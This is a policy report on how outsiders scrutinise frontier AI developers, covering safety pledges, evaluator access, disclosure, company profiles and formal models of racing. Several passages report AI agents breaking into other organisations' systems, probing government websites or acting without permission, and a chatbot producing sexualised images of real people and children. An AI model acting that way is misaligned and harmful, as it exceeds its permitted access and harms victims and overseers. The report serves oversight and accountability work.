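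The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should assess the safeguards. An independent board committee should oversee all of this and receive the reports.

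The accord sets no penalties and no timetable, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026). That article cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Commentators have questioned whether its controls are strict or clear enough, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and they don't appear to apply to the wider industry. The accord is vaguer than the Illinois audit law about what the auditor must be allowed to see and whether anyone will publish the findings.

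Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, as did the heads of the chip company AMD and the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon had already signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and have published frameworks, so not signing doesn't show that they are less careful than the signatories. Signing is also weak evidence of care, since xAI signed less than three months after the index's reviewers had found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

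### Coverage by company

The table shows which of the fifteen developers each source covers. The first four columns are outside assessments and the last three are pledges. SaferAI's column also shows which developers had published a safety framework by December 2025.

| Developer | AI Safety Index (2026) | SaferAI (2025) | AI Lab Watch (2025) | Stanford transparency index (2025) | Seoul | EU code (August 2025) | White House accord (2026) |
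|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Attended |
| Amazon | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attended |
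| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Xiaomi | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

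Five companies appear in all four assessments, and three appear in none. Timing partly explains the absences. The Future of Life Institute chose its companies about three months before Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, so a later edition may well include Moonshot. Safe Superintelligence's absence is harder to fix, because every assessment in the table depends on either a public model or published documents.

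The assessments also share evidence, so coverage of the leading companies is less varied than it looks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's records to assess safety research. The Institute's reviewers gave their own grades, but an error in the shared evidence could affect more than one assessment.

### Whose models the evaluators have tested

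Whether evaluators need a company's consent depends mostly on how they get access to the model. They can download an open-weight model without asking anyone. The British institute AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro this way, and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 and, in 2025, several DeepSeek models. The two Chinese companies could not have prevented these tests, but the tests came too late to affect the models' release. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also restricts the export of advanced chips to China, so it helps that outsiders can repeat its tests on the same weights.

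Evaluators can test a closed model through its public app or API once the company has released it. METR has published measurements of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. But this access usually leaves the company's filters on and excludes models the company uses only internally.

Testing a closed model before release normally requires the company's agreement. AISI has had early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CAISI's predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and later that year it and AISI tested one model from each company before release. METR had early access to Anthropic's latest model. Much of the evidence about how closed models behave without safeguards therefore comes from the companies that cooperate most with evaluators.

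Consent can also affect what evaluators learn. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their external testers, and that other companies disclose little about their testers' independence or freedom to publish. Only OpenAI explained how external testing related to its internal use of the model, and it conceded that the testing finished after a period of broad internal use. Any warning from those tests would have come too late for the staff already using the model, though it could still have reached the public in time.

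President Trump ordered the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In September, outsiders still could not easily tell how the reviews worked, and a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for them. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that Congress needs to see the framework before it writes its own rules, and that the public should be able to oversee the reviews.

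Governments have ways to act without a developer's consent. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, demand access to it through an API or to its source code, and fine a company that refuses. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The Commerce Department also used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its June release, according to the Future of Life Institute. None of these powers gives evaluators routine access to every frontier model before release.

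Some newer projects compare how models behave. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one that found large differences between leading models acting as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Such comparisons can include companies that have published no policies, which would help fill some of the gaps in the table.

### Whether disclosure attracts criticism

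The five companies that answered the AI Safety Index's survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. This is some evidence against the worry that existing scrutiny encourages secrecy by bringing more criticism to companies that disclose more of their safety problems. But the index partly rewards disclosure directly, and companies with better practices have more reason to answer. Answering could easily account for Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba, though not for Anthropic's lead over DeepSeek.

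The reviewers ranked Anthropic first for its safety framework, but one of them also wrote that its retreat from a pause commitment had undermined other companies' frameworks. DeepSeek got an F for having no framework, so it had no such commitments to weaken. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, a dashboard that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. It would therefore have little to record about DeepSeek.

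Press coverage of the index has focused on both low-ranked and top-ranked companies. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) led with the low grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. In July 2026, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) led with the top-ranked company, Anthropic, and a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. The Washington Post first reported that link, so this criticism began with journalists, not with a disclosure by Anthropic. Two articles are too few to show a general pattern.

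Careless reporting can also hurt a company that cooperates. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. In fact, Z.ai was fifth and DeepSeek eighth, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company that had answered the survey. The same article includes Mistral's objection that the index's framework does not suit the company's approach to developing AI. The objection is fair for some indicators, but Mistral can make its weights available and still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

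The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered other organisations' systems allow a more direct test. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked that month. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published a technical report in August. The attack would therefore have become public even if OpenAI had said nothing, although OpenAI's role might have stayed hidden. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites.

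On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The earliest break-ins happened before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June, but the institute couldn't have considered them because Anthropic had not yet announced them.

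Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report on such break-ins that names only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta may have had no similar incidents, or they may have missed them or kept them private. Both companies signed the White House accord, which asks them to stop their models from entering other systems, but none of its four layers obliges a company to tell the public when one does. Alibaba's agents have also acted without permission, according to the AI Safety Index. The reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with the problem properly, and its grade for current harms was higher than Meta's or xAI's.

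OpenAI's case is the clearest evidence that disclosure can hurt a developer, because California cites the company's own reports in its complaint. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so the state might have investigated OpenAI anyway. The FTC's inquiry is even weaker evidence of this. Baker Botts describes the inquiry as following the wave of break-ins, while Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

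Disclosure probably brings a company more detailed criticism, but the evidence doesn't show that it damages the company's reputation overall. OpenAI and Anthropic also have some of the most capable agents, so they may have had more incidents to report. A fair test would compare two companies that had similar incidents, where only one company reported them. Nobody can make that comparison unless a victim, an employee or a journalist reveals the other company's incidents.

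California's SB 53 may make it less risky for companies to report serious failures. Companies send their critical incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them out of public records and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. A company can then report a failure without giving its critics material to use against it, but evaluators and journalists won't be able to tell from the summaries which company had the failure.

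## Developers that receive less scrutiny

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answer surveys, let some outside evaluators test their models before release, and publish enough about their safety work for critics to debate it. Most other developers give outsiders much less information and access. To decide whether to spend time on these developers, an examiner needs to know how dangerous their models are and whether anyone can make the developers answer questions.

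### The case for concentrating on the leaders

The leading companies build the models that can do the most damage. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, jointly examined Kimi K3, the newest model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. They asked it to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never achieved the most serious result, an attack that can run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

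The followers are months behind the leaders, so studying the leaders also shows early what the followers will be able to build. xAI and Meta already face regulators and lawsuits on several continents, so another month of an evaluator's time might add little. Alibaba and DeepSeek are hard to influence. They ignored the AI Safety Index's survey, and a bad grade published in English would do little harm to a company whose main customers and regulators are in China.

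The leading developers still need scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached a danger threshold. If critics shifted their attention to other developers, the companies with the most capable models might find it easier to drop more of their promises.

This case is convincing for dangers that appear first in the best models, but less so for harm that other models can also do. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The real risk may be lower, since the simulated network had no defenders. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, whereas the testers had to switch off the safeguards on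 the American models. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

### xAI

xAI, which SpaceX renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October 2026, is close to the leaders on some tasks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under another of the company's names, includes results that outside firms measured. In August, Grok 4.6 came second to Anthropic's Opus 5 on a test of professional documents and analyses. On a test of very long software projects it finished 32%, against 50% for Opus 5. The company chose which tests to include.

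xAI has missed deadlines for its safety policy. In February 2025, it published a draft that applied only to future models not yet in development (xAI, 2025). It promised an update within three months but took six. In the meantime, it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety test results, although it had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft, which offered Grok 4 through its cloud service, found that the model was less aligned and scored lower on safety tests than the other models it had evaluated for direct sale there.

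xAI finally published a safety framework in August 2025. It allowed the company to release a model only if the model lied in fewer than half of cases on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI soon broke its policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, according to company documents cited by Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The December edition of the framework (xAI, 2025) kept the MASK limit and required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

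The current framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, omits both numbers. In it, xAI (2026) promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks are "acceptable", and mentions thresholds but doesn't specify them. This addresses one complaint from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who had found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, but outsiders still can't tell what would count as a breach.

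Six weeks later, the company wrote in the Grok 4.6 model card that the model was below the framework's safety thresholds for "dual-use knowledge", which could help with either legitimate research or weapons. Nobody outside the company can check this without knowing the thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. When researchers introduced the test in 2025, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own fields. A high score doesn't prove that the model could help someone make a weapon, but it would be useful to know what score xAI considers too high. Grok 4.6 also did well on tests of honesty and of refusing biological requests. These tests differ from the earlier ones, but the results suggest that the model might have met both of the old limits, which makes it harder to see why xAI removed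 them.

xAI's *Trust & Safety* page promises a detailed model card for every frontier model. Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 without one, according to the trade publication Forkast, although SpaceXAI did publish a card later. The Grok 4.6 card contains much more about safety, including tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). But Grok 4.6 produces only text. The card's figure of 0% compliance with requests for child abuse material therefore doesn't apply to the image generator, which has caused the company's worst known scandal.

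In December 2025, xAI let users of the social network X edit photographs of real people by asking Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in the eleven days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that depicted children. More than a dozen individuals had already sued when Virginia and Oregon became the first states to do so in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok* (2026).

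FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) reports the state's claim that xAI's safety team had two or three people before the image tool launched. It also reports the state's claims that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearing house in late 2025, and that police could not use over 90% of them at first because xAI had left out basic information about the users. No court has ruled on these claims. The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*.

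Many authorities can demand answers from xAI or its parent, but their powers often depend on which product caused the harm. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has used formal powers to get information from X, but it could not investigate images that people created in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. The European Commission has a similar difficulty with its investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had submitted three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. One of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission had not decided the case by early December 2026.

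SpaceX's stock market listing in 2026 gave outsiders another source of information, because companies have to tell investors about serious risks. Edser reported in PC Gamer that SpaceX listed Grok's "spicy mode", which produces sexual images, as one of those risks.

xAI sometimes responds to pressure. It restricted the Grok app in Britain after talking to Ofcom, even though Ofcom doubted its own powers there. In July a security researcher discovered that the company's coding tool was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed. The uploads apparently stopped soon after the researcher published the finding, and the company deleted the data, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The image problem has lasted much longer. Shortly before Virginia sued, state investigators found that Grok would still turn ordinary photographs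 into sexualised images.

xAI clearly doesn't lack critics, but most of them concentrate on sexual images. The missing thresholds have attracted much less attention, at a company with one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips. An evaluator who specialises in biological or cyber risks could probably find out more here than by repeating tests on Claude. A regulator could start by asking for the thresholds. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which asks companies to define measurable risk tiers, so the EU's AI Office has good reason to expect an answer.

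### Meta

Meta has become a stronger developer and, by the Future of Life Institute's grades, a somewhat more careful one. It ranked third among developers on the Artificial Analysis index by September 2026, and rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's AI Safety Index. According to METR, Meta's 2025 safety framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute's reviewers credit Meta with adding provisions on loss of control and with paying outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

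In the 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold and that it could not make safe. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta among the companies that have since weakened or dropped such promises. It also found that Meta's whistleblower protection policy was reasonable on paper, but that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta. In 2025, for example, Meta went to arbitration to stop a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical memoir. The case had little to do with AI, but an AI researcher at Meta considering reporting a safety problem will know about it.

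Meta's best-known AI failure involved children. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages. The following month the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies, including xAI and OpenAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots. American states and European regulators have long experience of forcing Meta to hand over documents. In October 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had properly assessed a new Instagram feature before launch.

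Another general inquiry into Meta would therefore probably add little. Less attention has gone to what Meta's framework still commits it to do, and that question has become more urgent as Meta's models improve. Someone could help a great deal by spending a week or two comparing the framework's two editions line by line.

### Mistral

Mistral is further from the frontier. It announced in December 2025 that Mistral Large 3 had entered the Arena leaderboard in sixth place among open models. Several Chinese developers were ahead of it even in that category. It has not published a safety framework, although it promised one in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute criticised its weak results on safety benchmarks and its leaders' habit of playing down the risks of frontier AI. Enkrypt AI, which sells safety tools and so has an interest in finding problems, reported in 2025 that two of Mistral's models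 were much more likely than rivals' models to produce text that sexualised children.

In its defence, Mistral says customers can add the controls they need because its models are open-weight. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that the remedy is open models under independent scrutiny. Mistral is right that a bank and a hospital may need different controls, but someone who wants to misuse a model won't add any. The remedy also works only if outsiders actually examine the models. AISI and CAISI have shown with Chinese models how much outsiders can learn from open weights.

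Mistral's models are so far behind the frontier that the lack of scrutiny probably does little harm at present. The European Commission has the most power over the company, which is based in Paris and signed the whole Code of Practice. European governments that choose Mistral to avoid depending on American companies have the strongest reason to ask for its test results, and as customers they can insist on seeing them.

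### The Chinese developers

Outsiders have very uneven information about the Chinese developers. The table gives the most useful recent evidence on six of them.

| Developer | Distance from the best models | What outsiders know about its safety work |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, by CAISI's overall measure | Published safety tests of R1 in 2025; no safety framework |
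| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max plausibly within a year | More open than its peers about misaligned behaviour; no safety framework |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cybersecurity | Some safety research in its products; no safety framework |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 third on a general index but well behind in cybersecurity | K3's safeguards did not prevent attack tests |
| ByteDance | Trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 | Keeps its main models closed, so outsiders can't download them |
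| Xiaomi | A recent entrant that publishes large open-weight models | Outsiders can download and test its models |

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's estimate that V4-Pro is eight months behind the US frontier. That is twice the average lag Epoch AI found for the best open-weight models, partly because CAISI and Epoch AI use different tests and calculate the lag differently.

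DeepSeek gets most of the foreign attention, but it isn't always the strongest Chinese developer. In November 2025, NIST reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. In April 2026, CAISI gave that ranking to DeepSeek's V4-Pro. By July 2026, Moonshot's K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight model in the government's cyber tests, scoring 32% against 24% on writing attacks. A regulator who had watched only DeepSeek since 2025 would have missed K3's rise.

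China regulates these companies more directly than their low grades suggest. Its Interim Measures for generative AI have covered services offered to the public in mainland China since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, usually before launch. Officials can inspect the company and require it to explain its training data and algorithms. They publish a list of registered services but not the assessments.

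A 2024 technical document, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, describes how companies should test their models. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Staff check the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 95% requirement is about as strict as the limit that xAI dropped.

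The company sends its results to the government, so it gets little credit for any of this in an index that grades public disclosure. An F for risk assessment can therefore mean that nobody outside China has seen the tests. Comparisons of Western pledges also leave out the domestic safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024.

The grades may also be too generous. The Future of Life Institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulations rather than safety leadership by the companies. Its reviewers called leaving plans for highly advanced AI entirely to the government "complete passivity". That seems harsh for a company whose government can close its service, but the rules do have large gaps. Many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination or commercial misconduct. The 2024 document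 mentions biological weapons and models that deceive people, but it sets no test for either. The rules also apply to services, so a filter DeepSeek adds to its Chinese app doesn't protect anyone from a person who downloads the weights.

In the supplement to a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that R1 was considerably safer in its own tests with the company's external filtering system than without it. Anyone who runs the open weights does so without that system. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models in 2025, and warned that these weaknesses and the models' censorship could harm developers and consumers.

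Foreign authorities have some influence too. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and within days the authority blocked it from processing Italians' data. Italy's competition authority had more success, closing a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek agreed to give users clearer warnings about false answers. Alibaba, which owns the shopping site AliExpress, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, have more to lose in Europe, but that gives European regulators little reason to ask about a chatbot available mainly in China.

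K3 also shows that outsiders can sometimes test an open-weight model before its weights are published. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, which left Moonshot only four days to act on them before that date. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests they could run. But a developer that gave testers better access and waited a month before publishing the weights could still decide against publishing them in light of the results.

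Chinese developers receive too little scrutiny, and this neglect is probably the most harmful in this group of companies. Their open models are good enough to help with some serious attacks, and there is less public evidence on biological risks than on cyberattacks. Foreign criticism may not change how Moonshot trains its next model, but testing still helps potential victims prepare. ByteDance is harder to scrutinize because testers can't download its main models, and only Chinese officials can easily demand to see its internal tests.

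### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are better known for their chips and data centres than for their models. None of the three had a model on Sexton's list of leading systems in May 2026. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP included at least one from Nvidia but none from Microsoft or Amazon.

All three have published safety frameworks, which makes them more open than Mistral or the Chinese developers. Microsoft and Amazon both track risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that do AI research. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says the company expects to revise it significantly as capabilities and the science of managing risks advance. Amazon went further in 2025 by publishing a report that evaluated its Nova Premier model against its framework and included tests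 by outside groups.

METR found that Nvidia's framework lacked capability thresholds of the kind most frameworks use. The framework gave conditions for stopping a model's development but none for stopping its deployment. The lack of deployment conditions matters more at Nvidia than it would at Amazon, because Nvidia publishes its models' weights and can't withdraw them afterwards.

These companies have caused few known harms as frontier developers, though Microsoft has had one relevant lapse. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with GPT-4 in India two years earlier, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first disputed this and later confirmed it. American and European authorities can question all three companies, as can the governments that buy their cloud services.

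For now, examiners lose little by neglecting the models that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia develop themselves. It would make more sense to ask these companies what they know about other developers' models. Microsoft tested Grok 4 and gave the public a warning that xAI had not provided. Microsoft kept offering the model, and customers could read the warning before choosing it. Other cloud companies may have similar results that they haven't published. Examiners should look at all three companies again whenever one of them starts a much larger training run, since they have the money and the chips to catch up quickly.

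### Unreleased models and internal use

Most scrutiny of AI models depends on their release. Evaluators test the version that the company plans to sell, users find its faults, and the model card usually describes it. But a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists, often with fewer restrictions than customers would have. The model may write code, run experiments or handle the company's own security systems.

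According to the Grok 4.6 card, xAI used an earlier version of the model, before release, to make Grok's chat service run faster. Over five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements and submitted seven changes to the company's code. Three of them now run in the live service, where the largest gain is about 3%. The work was useful, and there is no sign that anything went wrong. Still, an unreleased model changed software that serves the public, and outsiders can't tell how well xAI had tested it, because the company reports safety results only for the final version unless it notes otherwise.

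xAI presents this kind of work mainly as an advantage. The model card says that progress in AI research should lead to improvements in other areas. But the four main risk areas in xAI's current framework are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, and the framework doesn't list AI research separately. The Future of Life Institute had already criticised xAI for publishing no data on this capability as a danger. If a model can speed up the work that produces its successor, outsiders may have less time to notice a problem before the next model arrives.

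Current laws only partly cover developers' internal use of their models. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing and using a model, as well as from deploying it, but the public doesn't see the summaries of the risks from internal use that large developers send the state. China's Interim Measures and most of the EU's duties don't apply to models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public.

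Safe Superintelligence is the obvious concern among developers that receive less scrutiny. It has no known record of harm, but it has published no benchmark scores or safety tests. As long as its revenue is low, California can require little from it beyond incident reports. Nobody knows whether this lack of scrutiny is harmful, but a registry of planned models, like the one Toner and Fist discussed, would be a cheap way to find out more.

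The leaders probably use the most powerful unreleased models, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggested. If a leading company uses a model internally for three months before release, and its followers need another four to seven months to match it, the internal model would be seven to ten months ahead of anything the followers have. This strengthens the case for concentrating on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also means examiners should ask these companies which unreleased models their staff are already using, what those models can access, and who tested them first. The answers would be worth more than a second evaluation of a public chatbot.

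## How one company's speed could push rivals to go faster

The leading companies may also deserve closer scrutiny because of their effect on their rivals. If OpenAI releases a model early, Google and Anthropic might hurry to match it, and an evaluator who persuaded OpenAI to slow down could slow all three. In the earlier illustration, even a small spillover like this changed which company should get the second unit of scrutiny. People usually call this effect "racing", but the word covers two different reactions.

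### Two reactions that people call racing

A rival may develop or release models faster than it otherwise would. It may also take fewer precautions, for example by running fewer tests or releasing a model with weaker safeguards. Either can happen without the other. For example, a company that rents twice as many chips can train its next model sooner and still test it as thoroughly as the last one, while another may loosen its filters to please customers without releasing any model sooner.

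One company's speed can push a rival to go faster only if the rival knows or guesses what the company is doing, expects some benefit from arriving sooner, and has spare money, chips or staff. The rival must also have been going slower than it could. If it was already working at full speed because it expected competition, one more fast competitor won't speed it up.

One company's speed could push a rival to cut precautions only if the rival is free to cut them and would gain something it wants by doing so, such as time, computing power or a more useful product. Drug companies also gain a lot from being early, but they don't usually compete by skipping trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.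 The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, considered these pressures weaker in AI.

Suppose a developer plans ten weeks of training, four weeks of safety tests and two weeks of product work, but a competitor's launch makes it want to release three weeks sooner. It can't build a data centre in that time, and less training would give it a worse model, so the easiest way to save three weeks is to cut safety testing. Over a few weeks, a launch may therefore affect a rival's precautions more than how fast it can develop models. Over a few years, the rival can raise money and buy chips, so the launch may affect both.

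Speed can increase the danger even if every company tests as much as before, because it gives safety researchers, legislators and people who defend computer networks less time to prepare for each new model.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known formal model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

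A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 10, dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, while skill can add up to 10.

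Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which is at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if this number is above 1.

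More teams make the race more dangerous. A team with many competitors would probably lose if it were careful, so it gives up less by taking a risk.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weaker teams compensate by taking more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The second team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than that gap. The leader lowers its own safety just far enough to make this not worthwhile for the second team, so its safety level equals the gap divided by the enmity between teams, e. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and a smaller lead would make it choose an even lower one, so the closest races are the most dangerous.

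The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to a race with e at 1 and µ at 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

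In this model, the teams choose their safety level once, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed whenever they like, and finds that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress has time to build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The first result is therefore not a good reason for evaluators to stop publishing how capable each company's models are.

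The model also assumes that one company wins and the race then ends. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a race without a finish, in which companies only try to stay ahead. They add that being first may not be worth much, since later companies can learn from the first one's research. DeepSeek's cheap version of OpenAI's reasoning models suggests they are at least partly right. If so, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety than the model implies.

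### Speed as a separate choice

In the Oxford model, a team can gain speed only by giving up safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead keeps safety work fixed at 5% of each company's computing power and lets the companies choose how much to spend on making models more capable. A faster company gets its profits sooner and has better odds of winning a commercial prize. But everyone then has less time to learn how to make the models safe, and a catastrophe at any company ruins them all.

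Gan asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a company would accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from each month. For three racing companies, the delay would have to remove 8.3 percentage points. Impatience for profit accounts for 0.25 of these points, and another 0.5 arise because each company counts only its own third of the danger. The remaining 7.5 come from the risk of losing the prize to a faster rival. If one rule slowed all three companies equally, none would lose ground, and a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

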